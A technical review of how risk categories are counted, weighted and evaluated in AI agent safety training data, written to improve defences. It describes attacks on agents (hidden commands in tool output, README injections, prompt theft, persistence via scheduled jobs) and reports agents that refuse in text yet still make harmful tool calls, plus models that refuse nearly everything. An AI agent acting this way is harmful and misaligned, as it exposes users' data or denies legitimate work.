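# Rebalancing and reweighting risk categories in agent safety training data

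## Risk categories and training mixtures for agent safety

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can send email, run shell commands, query a database or move money, and it works through tasks in many steps with little supervision. To train agents to act safely, developers use large pools of practice situations, which other language models often write. They sort each pool by type of risk, such as privacy leakage, financial harm or damage to computer systems. These categories are rarely equal in size. A model writing the situations can easily produce thousands of data leaks but only a handful of cases in which somebody could get hurt. Rebalancing changes how many examples of each category enter training, while reweighting changes how much each example counts.

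A scenario is a practice situation made up of a task, some tools and the state of an environment, in which an unsafe action is possible. The danger may come from a malicious user or from an instruction hidden in a web page. It can also arise without any hostile input, as when a user vaguely asks for temporary files to be cleaned up and the agent deletes important directories. A trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results from one attempt at a scenario. *AgentDoG* (Liu, Ren, Qian and colleagues, 2026) represents a trajectory as a series of steps $t_i = (a_i, o_i)$, each an action followed by an observation, and labels the whole trajectory unsafe if any step is unsafe, even if the closing message is harmless.

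That rule matters because what an agent says can differ from what it does. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of refusals in tool-using models, gives an example involving patient records. A model refuses in text to describe how to access the records, but still calls `query_clinical_data(dataset="patient_records")` when that tool is available. Anyone grading only the final text would miss the harmful call and mark the trajectory safe.

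*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. In some cases, a model made unsafe tool calls for as many as 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. A result about balancing safety data for chat models therefore remains unconfirmed for agents until someone repeats the experiment on agents.

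### How a policy model learns from scenarios

The policy model acts as the agent, while a guard model reads requests or trajectories and labels them safe or unsafe. Developers can train both on the same kind of data, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

The simplest way to train a policy model is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects trajectories where an agent handles a danger well and trains the model to imitate them. *AgentDoG 1.5* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) built its demonstrations by taking ordinary tool-use trajectories, injecting a risk into the user's query, the tool description, the tool call or the tool's response, and having a language model write the safe decision. Where possible, the agent refuses the injected part and still finishes the harmless part of the task. The laboratory fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B,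 a small open model, on 28,705 of these trajectories, along with 50,000 benign ones to keep it from learning to refuse everything.

Preference optimization uses pairs instead. For a given input $x$ there is a better response $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, and training widens the gap between their probabilities. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) writes out as

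$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[(s_\theta^+ - s_\theta^-) - (s_{\text{ref}}^+ - s_{\text{ref}}^-)\right]\right)\right]$$

Here $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the log-probabilities of the two responses, under the model in training ($\theta$) and under a frozen copy (ref). The function $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss changes. The loss falls as the model's margin in favor of the better response grows relative to the frozen copy's.

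For agents, it is hard to decide what should count as a preference pair. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) scores whole trajectories for safety and for helpfulness, and uses the scores to decide which to prefer. *SafeBranch* (2026), working with embodied agents (agents that act in a physical or simulated space), found that pairs from separate attempts barely changed the model from its untrained baseline, while pairs that branched from the same decision point did work. If this holds for other agents, badly built pairs in a scarce category may have almost no effect, however heavily they are weighted.

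Reinforcement learning trains a model without demonstrations. The model attempts a scenario, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the better-scoring behavior more likely. Much recent work uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same prompt. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for agent safety, samples eight attempts per prompt. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gives one reward to the whole trajectory and masks the tools' output during the update, so that the model learns only from text it wrote.

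The reward can also weight safety against task success. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, the reward on scenarios with an injected attack is $0.25\,US + 0.25\,S + 0.5\,U$, where $U$ measures task success and $S$ measures safety. If both range from 0 to 1, an agent that completes the task and resists the attack earns 1, one that completes the task but falls for the attack earns 0.5, and one that safely abandons the task earns 0.25. Balancing the categories in the pool would not change this ordering.

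### Where the risk enters, how the agent fails, what harm follows

A risk category is a label for the kind of danger in a scenario. A flat list of topics (weapons, hate speech, self-harm) works fairly well for chat models, but it soon becomes inadequate for agents because it mixes different types of labels. Liu and colleagues point to lists that include both "prompt injection" and "unauthorized access", although prompt injection is a way danger enters and unauthorized access happens afterward. One trajectory can easily involve both, so the category it is counted under depends on which label the annotator happens to pick.

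Their taxonomy splits the question along three axes, and every unsafe trajectory receives one primary label on each.

| Axis | What it records | Labels in *AgentDoG* | Labels in *AgentDoG 1.5* | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Where the danger enters | 8 | 15 | Malicious user instruction, indirect prompt injection, corrupted tool feedback |
| Failure mode | How the agent goes wrong | 14 | 21 | Over-privileged action, incorrect tool parameters, unauthorized disclosure |
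| Real-world harm | What damage follows | 10 | 11 | Privacy, financial, physical and health |

The extra labels in the later version mostly cover coding agents and personal agents. Coding agents such as Codex may encounter an attack in a repository's README file. Personal agents such as OpenClaw keep memory between sessions and can send a message to the wrong recipient.

One of the annotated trajectories in *AgentDoG* illustrates the labeling axes. A user asks an agent to find the most active contributor in a workplace group and congratulate that person. A tool returns screenshots containing a hidden command to forward everything to an outside phone number. The agent notices the command and declines to execute it, but a few steps later it sends screenshots to an unverified number anyway. It finishes by publicly congratulating the wrong person. The trajectory is labeled as indirect prompt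 injection (source), tool misuse in a specific context (failure mode) and functional and opportunity harm (harm). The harm label is debatable, since screenshots went to a stranger and many annotators would have chosen privacy.

Some labels on different axes are very close in meaning, although the axes are described as orthogonal. For example, it is hard to think of many trajectories with the failure mode "unauthorized information disclosure" but without the harm "privacy and confidentiality harm". *AgentDoG* itself presents unauthorized access as a consequence in its introduction and as a form of agent behavior a page later.

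Automatic labeling is also much less reliable on some axes than on others. On a benchmark of agent trajectories, the best guard model in *AgentDoG 1.5* correctly identified the risk source 75.2% of the time and the harm 62.9% of the time, but the failure mode only 27.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 correctly identified the failure mode 13.5% of the time. Labels in a generated pool are more accurate than those figures suggest, because they usually come from the plan behind each scenario, with later checks that the trajectory matches the plan. But when a classifier sorts an existing pool, counts by failure mode are much less reliable than counts by risk source.

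*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, divides risks differently. It uses ten risk categories for the harmful outcome, such as data exfiltration or destructive actions, and ten attack strategies for how the harmful aim is disguised. "Financial harm" in one dataset and "resource exhaustion" in another may cover some of the same scenarios, which makes category-level results hard to compare across papers.

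### Counting scenarios on one axis and on several

An invented pool makes the arithmetic concrete, and it recurs in later sections. It holds 10,000 scenarios with one label each, for the type of harm:

| Risk category | Scenarios | Pool share | Average uses per scenario in 10,000 equal-weight draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy leakage | 5,000 | 50% | 0.4 |
| Financial harm | 2,500 | 25% | 0.8 |
| System damage | 1,500 | 15% | 1.3 |
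| Misinformation | 900 | 9% | 2.2 |
| Physical safety | 100 | 1% | 20 |

The second column gives marginal counts, which add up scenarios along one axis and ignore the others. A joint count covers a combination of labels, such as physical harm that enters through corrupted tool feedback and happens because the agent failed to check the tool's output. Marginal counts can seem adequate even when most joint counts are zero.

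The labels in *AgentDoG 1.5* allow 15 × 21 × 11 = 3,465 combinations of risk source, failure mode and harm. If 10,000 scenarios were spread evenly over them, each combination would get fewer than three. Physical safety is a single harm with 15 × 21 = 315 combinations of source and failure mode, so 100 physical safety scenarios would leave at least 215 of those combinations without an example. A developer could therefore truthfully report that the pool "covers physical safety" while having no examples of most of these combinations.

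Some cells can stay empty because their labels make little sense together, or because a label exists only for coding agents or only for personal ones. *AgentHazard* uses a coarser scheme, with 100 cells for 2,653 test instances, or about 27 per cell on average. It still leaves the cells uneven on purpose, because some pairs of category and strategy kept producing brittle or overly explicit cases. Finer labels let a developer target risks more precisely but leave fewer examples in each cell.

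### Pool share, mixture weight and deployment frequency

The third column of the table gives each category's pool share, the fraction of available scenarios that belong to it. The mixture weight is the fraction of training that the category receives. If training draws scenarios at random, the two are the same, and physical safety gets 1% of the draws. A developer who gives all five categories equal weight raises that to 20%. In a run of 10,000 draws, physical safety then gets 2,000 draws from 100 scenarios, so each scenario comes up about 20 times, while more than half of the privacy scenarios may never come up.

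A category's mixture weight can mean its share of the examples drawn or its share of the total loss, and the two can differ. If the loss is summed over every token the model writes, a category with long trajectories has a larger share of the loss than of the draws. Benign data also reduces every risk category's share. Safety trajectories make up about 36% of the fine-tuning set in *AgentDoG 1.5*, so a category with 1% of the safety data would make up less than 0.4% of the whole set.

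Deployment frequency, meaning how often a type of danger arises when people use the agent, is a separate matter. A generated pool reveals very little about it, because the pool's counts depend on the generator's instructions and the filters. Physical safety might make up 1% of the pool and 0.01% of real use, or 5% of real use for an agent that controls household devices. Severity is also separate from frequency. A developer could sensibly give a category far more weight than its frequency suggests because one failure would be terrible, but that is a value judgment that can't be derived from counts.

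### Measuring the result

The unsafe rate of a category is the share of its test scenarios in which the model acts unsafely. Some benchmarks, including Agent-SafetyBench, report the complement, the safe rate. The fine-tuning in *AgentDoG 1.5* raised Qwen3.5-4B's safe rate on Agent-SafetyBench from 34.37% to 53.23%, so the unsafe rate fell from 65.63% to 46.77%. Most of that gain may not have come from safety data, since fine-tuning on the benign trajectories alone raised the safe rate to 49.25%. Tests that use adversarial prompts usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that work.

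An agent that does nothing will have a low unsafe rate, so agents also need to be tested on harmless tasks for over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate task because it resembles a harmful one. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned several open models on 80 harmful requests paired with refusals and 80 benign examples. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful tool calls afterward, but its rate of calling tools on benign requests also fell, to 80.7%. Two other models stopped calling tools on benign requests altogether, yet would have looked excellent if judged only by their unsafe rate. The pilot used a single random seed and could not distinguish learned caution from damage to tool use.

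Evaluators must also choose between an average and a worst-category score. Suppose a model has an unsafe rate of 10% in four categories of the invented pool and 60% in the fifth, physical safety. If the test set has the same proportions as the pool, the average is 10.5%. Eliminating every physical safety failure would lower the average only to 9.9%, which most people would put down to noise, but it would lower the worst-category score from 60% to 10%. However, the worst-category score is unreliable when a category has few scenarios. A test set of 1,000 scenarios in these proportions has ten for physical safety, and a rate measured on ten scenarios can easily be off by 15 percentage points.

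Real agents show spreads of this size. When Feng and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B inside OpenClaw, attacks succeeded 59.18% of the time overall, but 18.56% of the time for theft of hidden prompts and 77.39% for data exfiltration. Models can also rank differently by overall rate than by worst-category rate. In the same framework, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had a lower overall attack success rate than Kimi-K2 (64.06% against 71.10%), but its rate for compliance bypass, its worst category, was 85.57%, while Kimi-K2's rate did not exceed 80% in any category.

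## Whether scarce categories become unsafe categories

Most rebalancing rests on a simple argument:

1. Generators and filters leave a pool with many more scenarios in some risk categories than in others.
2. A model that trains on few scenarios from a category will be less safe in that category.
3. Giving the scarce category more weight in training will therefore make the model safer there.

Some developers already act on this argument, even though it means discarding data. *DT-Guard* (2026), a guard model project, resampled nine risk types to limit "head-category dominance" and adjusted the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Together, the two steps shrank the training set from 1,121,574 samples to 811,897, a reduction that makes sense only if the imbalance was doing harm.

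Uneven pools are easy to find, but there is little evidence that the unevenness makes rare categories unsafe, and most of that evidence comes from chat models.

### Why generated pools are uneven

The construction of AgentHazard, the computer-use benchmark from Feng and colleagues, shows how a pool becomes uneven. A generator model filled in task templates for every combination of risk category and attack strategy, producing more than 8,000 candidates. The team ran these in sandboxes and discarded any that were incoherent or would not execute. Language models then checked whether the rest led to the intended harm, and human reviewers removed near-duplicates and corrected category labels. This left 2,653 instances, at most a third of the candidates.

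Whether a danger stayed in the dataset depended largely on how well it fitted into a realistic workflow that ran reliably. Feng and colleagues accepted the imbalance because they cared more about realism than uniform coverage. Category counts produced this way mostly reflect how easy the scenarios are to build. A scenario in which an agent could injure somebody may need simulated devices and sensors, any of which can break.

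AgentHazard seems to be uneven mostly across combinations of category and strategy. The percentages published for most models fit a test of 1,000 instances with 95 to 115 in each risk category, so the categories were close to equal in size in testing. Other agent collections are much more lopsided. In *SkillAtlas* (2026), a library of recorded attacks on agent skills, two of the eight risk categories (data exfiltration, and bias and manipulation) make up 75.8% of the 3,014 cases. The other six average about 120 cases each.

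Generators also refuse to write some material. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) notes that safety-trained models rarely produce unsafe responses. The Qwen Team therefore used a base model, which has had no safety training, to write the unsafe examples for its guard models. A developer who uses a safety-trained generator will probably get the fewest examples in the categories it refuses most firmly.

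Templates can skew the counts as well. The Qwen Team generated prompts from a list of keywords for each category. A category with an obvious vocabulary, such as explosives, can easily yield more distinct prompts than one without. *RUBAS* sometimes leaves the risk category blank for the generator to fill in. This adds variety, but part of the distribution then depends on the generator's tendencies.

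Datasets compiled by people are skewed too. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, used GPT-4 to sort the prompts of ten earlier safety datasets into 44 topics. Fraud, system intrusion, sexual content and social stereotypes were overrepresented, while self-harm, animal-related crimes and violations of personal privacy were rare. Self-harm was roughly three times rarer than fraud ("over" three times in the abstract, "nearly" in the introduction). The team wanted a balanced benchmark with only ten prompts per topic, but many topics had fewer after filtering, so they wrote new prompts.

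All ten of those datasets were for evaluating chat models. They reflect what researchers thought to test, and a model's training data may be quite different.

### Uneven gains in a safety-trained chat model

The result that comes closest to supporting the scarcity argument is about a chat model. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation an attacker needs to make a model comply with harmful requests. They compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, which is the same model after reinforcement learning for safety. Their main measure is the average computation spent per request by the point at which half of the attacks have succeeded:

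$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\left\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \geq 0.5\right\}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of queries the attacker may make, $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of attacks that succeed within that limit, and $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ is the average computation used. A higher value means the model is harder to break. A companion measure, average efficiency, is the risk an attacker gains per unit of computation, so a lower value is better.

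They broke the results down by harm category on two benchmarks, using a single family of attacks.

| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 200 | 100 |
| Harm categories | 6 | 10 |
| Range across categories in SafeRL | About fivefold | About threefold |
| Hardest category to break | Harassment and bullying | Expert advice |
| Easiest category to break | Cybercrime and unauthorized intrusion | Privacy |
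| Largest gains over the base model | Harassment, misinformation, general harm | Expert advice, disinformation |
| Cheaper to exploit than in the base model | Cybercrime, illegal activities and one disputed category | Privacy, government decision-making, fraud, malware |

The paper is inconsistent about the third category that became easier to exploit. The text lists chemical and biological weapons, but the caption of the matching figure lists misinformation, which the text includes among the largest gains.

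Across all HarmBench requests, safety training raised the computation needed under this attack by only 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations. That change is small compared with the fivefold range between categories, and the average does not show that some categories became easier to exploit.

The exact size of the range is uncertain because Ehghaghi and colleagues tried only seven query limits between 0 and 10, so $C_{@0.5}$ can take only a handful of values in any one run. A small difference in risk near the halfway mark can move a category from one value to the next. The ranking may also depend on the attack. Against a different family of attacks, SafeRL was easier to break overall than the base model. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on natural-language prompts that did not resemble those attacks.

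Ehghaghi and colleagues write that the differences between categories "likely" come from imbalances in the safety training data. As support, they cite the skew that Xie and colleagues found and describe it as a property of fine-tuning datasets, but it was found in ten evaluation datasets. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not count the categories in SafeRL's own training data.

That data came from WildJailbreak, introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). The dataset contains 50,050 plainly harmful prompts that GPT-4 wrote across 13 risk categories, along with prompts that disguise such requests as jailbreaks. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team had Qwen3-4B answer each harmful prompt eight times and dropped every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. This left 13,700 prompts for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode.

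With this filter, a category can be scarce because the model was already weak in it, rather than weak because it was scarce. Suppose the model answers a prompt unsafely with probability $p$, independently each time. The prompt then survives with probability $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$, which is 99% at $p = 0.5$, 34% at $p = 0.95$ and 8% at $p = 0.99$. A category in which the model nearly always fails would therefore lose most of its prompts, and a category that the model already handled well would shrink just as much. Even an accurate count of the final training set would not settle what caused the uneven gains.

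### Experiments that vary the counts

A proper test would train several copies of a model on datasets that differ only in the number of scenarios from one category. A short search found no such experiment on agents.

The closest match is *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), which trained parts of a language model on 20, 50 or 100 safe samples for each of four harm categories, including cybercrime and economic crime. The four categories always had equal numbers of samples, for a total of 80 to 400, so the design can show whether 100 samples per category work better than 20, but not whether a model is less safe in a category that has fewer samples than the others.

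*WildTeaming at Scale* varied the total amount of safety data used to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Adding just 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 general ones made the model much safer, but it took up to 60,000 to score above 95% on a measure that combines resisting harmful requests with answering harmless ones. If single categories follow a similar curve, with large early gains and slow later ones, then a category's number of examples matters much more than its share of the pool. In the invented pool from the previous section, physical safety has 100 scenarios, a 1% share. If the whole pool were 100 times larger, the share would still be 1%, but physical safety would have 10,000 scenarios, and it's hard to see why the model would still be short of examples.

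In the same study, a model trained only on plain requests, both harmful and harmless, still complied with 57.5% of jailbreak-style requests, compared with 1.7% for a model trained on both styles. This supports the idea that a large enough gap in the training data leaves a model less safe on the kind of request that is missing. However, the data lacked a style of request rather than a type of harm, and having no examples is much more extreme than having a few.

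*No Safe Dose* (2026) found that in image generators, a category's share of the unsafe training images did not predict its effect on what the model produced. This is some evidence against the idea that scarce categories become unsafe. It is weak evidence for agent safety data, which teaches an agent to avoid harm, because the experiment used data that teaches a model harmful content. It still shows that the link between a category's share and a model's behavior needs testing.

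For agents, the easiest test would be to thin out a category that is already strong, which needs no new data. A developer with the invented pool could cut privacy leakage from 5,000 scenarios to a random 100, keep the number of training draws the same, and train again. If the unsafe rate for privacy jumps, scarcity matters at that scale. If it barely moves, 100 scenarios are enough for at least one category, and the weakness of physical safety probably has some other cause. A small change could also mean that training on the other categories protects privacy, much as safety learned on 55 filesystem tasks carried over to eight untrained tool domains in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026).

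One such run wouldn't be enough, because training runs differ by chance and privacy may be an easy category to learn. The developer would need to repeat the cut with several seeds and on at least one other category that has many examples.

### Other explanations for a weak category

A developer should check whether a weakness comes from the model before blaming the training data. Feng and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B in two agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. In OpenClaw, theft of hidden prompts succeeded only 18.6% of the time. In IFlow it succeeded 80.4% of the time, and every category fell between 79.1% and 87.9%. The model and its training data were the same in both, so scarcity in that data can't explain why prompt theft was by far the safest category in OpenClaw and roughly as bad as the rest in IFlow. Feng and colleagues point to differences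 in system prompts, tool routing and permissions.

Some dangers are inherently harder to notice than others. Feng and colleagues found high attack success rates for establishing persistence (planting a way to get back into a system later) and for resource exhaustion. They suggest that this is because both consist of routine operations that don't look dangerous. For example, adding a scheduled job is normal work for a coding agent, but it can also give an attacker a way back into the system.

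Safe behavior may also be harder to learn in general. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared agents that imitate a safe teacher with agents that imitate a teacher who ignores safety. The agents included a LLaMA-3.2 model doing customer-relations work and one that steered a simulated quadcopter. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher's behavior carried over much less well to new ones. An agent can therefore behave safely in a category's training scenarios and still behave unsafely when the task changes.

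To test whether a category is weak because it is scarce or because it is difficult, a developer can train on the same number of scenarios from every category. The gap between categories should mostly close if scarcity caused it and remain if difficulty did. Comparing models from different developers also helps. If the same category is weak in all of them, under several frameworks, difficulty is the more likely cause, although developers who use similar generators may also have similar shortages.

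During pretraining, a language model has probably read far more about stolen passwords than about which valve settings are dangerous in a particular factory. An agent can't avoid a danger it doesn't recognize. But ignorance can also make a model look safe, because an agent that doesn't know how to carry out an attack will fail even if it is willing.

One check is to describe the situation to the model in plain text and ask what could go wrong. A wrong answer suggests that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, but a right answer is weaker evidence because models often refuse in text what they go on to do with tools. A stronger check is to apply identical safety training to two base models with different pretraining. If only one of them is weak in the category, the number of examples in the safety data can't fully explain the weakness.

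Bad labels may make a category unsafe even when it has plenty of scenarios. Its supposedly safe demonstrations may in fact be unsafe, or its grader may keep rewarding the wrong behavior. The Qwen Team had several language models vote on the labels for its guard model data, and found enough noise to add a cleaning stage. Cleaning raised average scores by a modest 0.5 to 1.1 points, but an average over whole benchmarks could hide a larger gain in a badly labeled category.

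To test whether a category is weak because it is small, a developer can hand-check equal samples from it and from a strong category, correct the errors, and retrain on the same number of examples, with no new scenarios. If the weak category recovers, its size was not the problem.

Errors in testing can produce the same pattern. The judge in *Risk Under Pressure* was an 8-billion-parameter model that received only the first 1,500 characters of each response, and the software counted a response as safe whenever it could not parse the judge's verdict. This setup might well score a category with long answers, such as code, differently from one with short answers. When the Qwen Team evaluated SafeRL in non-thinking mode, one judge model rated 86.5% of the responses safe and another rated 98.1% safe.

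A category can look unsafe because the policy on it is ambiguous. In Xie and colleagues' tests, most chat models answered requests for legal advice, and only Gemini-1.5-flash consistently refused them. Counting every answer as a failure would make legal advice look like a serious weakness in almost every model, though most developers presumably want their models to give it.

Guard models show how large this effect can be. Qwen3Guard labels borderline content "controversial", and its accuracy depends on whether that label is counted as safe or unsafe. On ToxicChat, a dataset with permissive labels, the 4-billion-parameter version has an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 82.8 if controversial counts as safe and 69.5 if it counts as unsafe. On the stricter Aegis dataset, the score is 76.3 if controversial counts as safe and 90.8 if it counts as unsafe.

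To detect this, several people should label the weak category's scenarios independently. If they disagree much more often than they do in other categories, and the model's apparent failures are mostly on the disputed scenarios, the policy needs rewriting. More scenarios labeled under the same unclear policy would only add disagreement.

A broad category can have many examples overall but few of a particular risk. Xie and colleagues split the older category "illegal activities" into narrower topics such as fraud and animal-related crimes because it mixed very different requests. An agent category such as system damage could contain 1,500 scenarios, nearly all of them about deleted files and only three about corrupted backups. An agent trained on them could still ruin backups even though the category appears to have enough scenarios.

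A category can have enough examples overall but too few in some subgroups. A developer can check for this by splitting the weak category, for example by risk source or failure mode, and seeing whether a few subgroups account for most of the failures. New examples should then help if they come from the right subgroup. If most of the existing examples involve deleted files, raising the weight of the whole category would mostly give the agent more practice with deleted files.

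### Worst categories that are only noise

Sometimes there's no weak category to explain. Suppose an agent has a true unsafe rate of exactly 10% in each of ten categories, and each category gets 20 test scenarios. The chance that a particular category shows five or more failures, an observed rate of at least 25%, is about 4.3%. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.043)^{10} \approx 0.36$$

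So in more than a third of such evaluations, a category will look two and a half times as dangerous as it is. The worst of the ten categories will show about 21% on average.

A developer might respond to the bad result by raising that category's mixture weight, retraining, and testing again on 20 fresh scenarios. Even if the change did nothing, the new unsafe rate will average 10%, and the developer will probably believe that reweighting cut the rate by more than half. The simplest protection is to retest the original model on new scenarios before changing anything. Larger tests also help. With 100 scenarios per category, the chance that any category shows an unsafe rate of 25% or more falls to roughly one in 8,000.

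More categories make the problem worse. Xie and colleagues' balanced benchmark has 44 topics with ten prompts each, before variations in wording. If a model's true rate of compliance were 10% in every topic, the chance that at least one topic would have a measured rate of 30% or higher would be about 96%. JailbreakBench also has about ten requests per category. Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated their attacks with ten random seeds, which reduces the effect of chance on each attack, but they still tested all of privacy with the same ten or so requests. By contrast, the gap of nearly 60 percentage points between Qwen3-32B's best and worst categories in OpenClaw, with about 100 tests in each, is far too wide to be due to chance.

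Small categories are especially likely to get extreme scores by chance when the test set comes from the same pool as the training set. Suppose a pool contains 5,000 privacy scenarios and 100 physical safety scenarios, and 10% of each is held out for testing. Privacy then has 500 test scenarios and physical safety has ten. If the true unsafe rate is 10% in both, the measured rate for privacy will be close to 10%, but physical safety has a 7% chance of showing 30% or more and a 35% chance of showing no failures at all. Across many evaluations, scarce categories will therefore appear unusually often at both the top and bottom of the safety rankings. Someone who looks only at the bottom will mistake this noise for evidence that scarcity causes weakness.

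### Whether extra weight repairs a weak category

Even where a category is unsafe because it is scarce, extra weight repeats the same scenarios in training without adding new ones. It also changes the model's estimate of how common danger is, and the clearest evidence of this comes from guard models.

*TWGuard* (2026) trained a guard model on data from Taiwan in which only 7.2% of the examples were unsafe, and compared it with a version trained on a balanced set. The balanced version caught slightly more of the unsafe content. It also raised more false alarms, and its overall F1 score was slightly lower. The Qwen Team likewise found that doubling the proportion of safe examples, starting from an even split, led its guard model to pass borderline content that it had previously marked unsafe. (A later passage of the same report describes the effect in the opposite direction, apparently by mistake.)

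Both results concern the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, not the ratio between risk categories, and a guard model only has to classify. Still, they suggest that changing proportions may mainly shift a model's threshold for judging something unsafe, without improving its ability to distinguish safe from unsafe. Similarly, giving extra weight to dangerous financial scenarios could teach an agent to refuse payments in general, which would lower both its unsafe rate for financial harm and its usefulness.

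*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an extreme case of over-refusal in a chat model. When the model was rewarded only for safe responses, one judge rated 99.7% of its responses safe, but its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When it was also rewarded for helpfulness and penalized for refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3%, and the same judge rated 86.5% of responses safe. The Qwen Team changed the reward, not the category weights, but raising a category's weight could have a similar effect within that category. Tests for over-refusal should therefore include harmless tasks from the same category, such as ordinary payments alongside fraudulent ones.

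## Choosing target shares and balancing by count

Before correcting an uneven pool, a developer has to decide what share of training each category should get. "Balanced" usually means equal shares, but misinformation and physical safety may not deserve the same amount of training. The developer could instead set each share by how often the danger comes up in real use, how much damage it does, or how badly the current model handles it.

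### Four possible targets

These targets can produce very different mixtures from the same pool. To illustrate with the invented pool, suppose that out of every 1,000 dangerous situations the deployed agent meets, 400 involve privacy, 100 financial harm, 300 system damage, 195 misinformation and 5 physical safety. The developer rates a single failure in these categories at 2, 5, 2, 1 and 50 units of harm, respectively. As in an earlier example, the agent's unsafe rate is 60% for physical safety and 10% for the other categories.

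| Risk category | Pool share | Equal shares | Deployment frequency | Frequency × severity | Current unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy leakage | 50% | 20% | 40% | 34% | 10% |
| Financial harm | 25% | 20% | 10% | 21% | 10% |
| System damage | 15% | 20% | 30% | 26% | 10% |
| Misinformation | 9% | 20% | 19.5% | 8% | 10% |
| Physical safety | 1% | 20% | 0.5% | 11% | 60% |

Equal shares require no knowledge of how people will use the agent, which is useful before launch. They also keep any category from almost vanishing from training. However, they treat every category as equally important, which few developers believe, and they require training the agent on the same 100 physical safety scenarios repeatedly.

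Matching deployment frequency makes sense if the goal is to minimize the number of failures, whatever their consequences. Here it would halve physical safety's already tiny share. Frequencies are also hard to know in advance, and they can change in response to the agent. If an agent is easily tricked into making payments, attackers will send it more fraudulent payment requests. Past frequency is therefore a better guide to accidents, such as deleting the wrong folder, than to attacks.

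Multiplying frequency by severity brings the target closer to total harm, which is what most people care about. But severity ratings are largely guesswork. If the developer rated a physical safety failure at 200 units instead of 50, that category's share would rise from 11% to 32%.

Setting shares by current unsafe rates puts more training where the model has the most room to improve. But measured unsafe rates are noisy in small categories, and a category with bad labels or an ambiguous policy could get most of the training without the model becoming any safer there. In the invented pool, giving physical safety 60% of 10,000 draws would mean using each of its scenarios 60 times.

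Even a developer who knew the frequencies and severities exactly shouldn't copy them straight into the mixture. Let $w_k$ be the importance of category $k$ (its frequency times its severity), and suppose its unsafe rate falls with the number of training scenarios $n_k$ as $a_k n_k^{-b}$. Here $a_k$ reflects how hard the category is, and $b$ how quickly training helps. For a fixed total number of scenarios, the expected harm $\sum_k w_k a_k n_k^{-b}$ is lowest when

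$$n_k \propto (w_k a_k)^{1/(1+b)}$$

At that point, one more scenario would reduce harm by the same amount in every category. If $b = 1$ and two categories are equally hard, one that is 100 times as important should get only 10 times as many scenarios, because each scenario added to it reduces harm by less than the one before. If all categories in the invented pool were equally hard, physical safety's share would rise from 11% to 15%.

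The formula assumes that training on one category never helps another and that new scenarios never run out. The second assumption fails for a category with 100 scenarios. Nobody seems to have measured $b$ for an agent's risk categories either, so the formula is mainly a reason to choose shares somewhat more even than importance alone would suggest.

### How the taxonomy changes the target

When every category gets an equal share, how much training each risk gets depends on how the developer divides the categories. If the developer splits privacy leakage into ten labels, such as leaked passwords, leaked medical records and leaked locations, the pool has 14 labels instead of five, each with a share of about 7%. Privacy as a whole rises from 20% of training to 71%, and physical safety falls from 20% to 7%, although the scenarios and the dangers are the same.

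This effect can be large in published taxonomies. *AgentDoG* has 14 failure modes, and four of them are kinds of improper tool use, such as wrong parameters and failure to check a tool's output. If every failure mode had an equal share, improper tool use would get 29% of the data. If those four were merged into one label, leaving 11 failure modes, it would get 9%. The eight risk sources belong to four broader groups. The group for external tools and services has three labels, while the group for the agent's own internal failures has one. Internal failures would therefore get 12.5% of the data if the labels had equal shares and 25% if the groups did.

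Shares based on current weakness have the same problem. If privacy has an unsafe rate of 10% and the developer splits it into ten labels that each have the same rate, privacy's combined weight relative to any other category rises tenfold. Targets based on frequency, with or without severity, are much more stable, because the ten labels' frequencies add up to privacy's original frequency.

A developer who wants equal shares can reduce the problem by assigning them in stages, first to broad groups and then to the labels within each group. With five broad groups, privacy gets 20%, and each of its ten labels gets 2%. The result still depends on the choice of broad groups, but there are fewer groups than labels, so it is easier to debate whether each deserves its share.

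### Caps, quotas and power-law sampling

The crudest way to reach a target is down-sampling, which means discarding scenarios. The developer can cap the number of scenarios per category and drop the excess at random. A cap of 1,000 would shrink the invented pool from 10,000 scenarios to 4,000 and raise physical safety only from 1% to 2.5%. Equal shares would require a cap of 100, which would discard 95% of the pool. A less wasteful version draws a new subset from the large categories on each pass through the data, so that most scenarios are eventually used.

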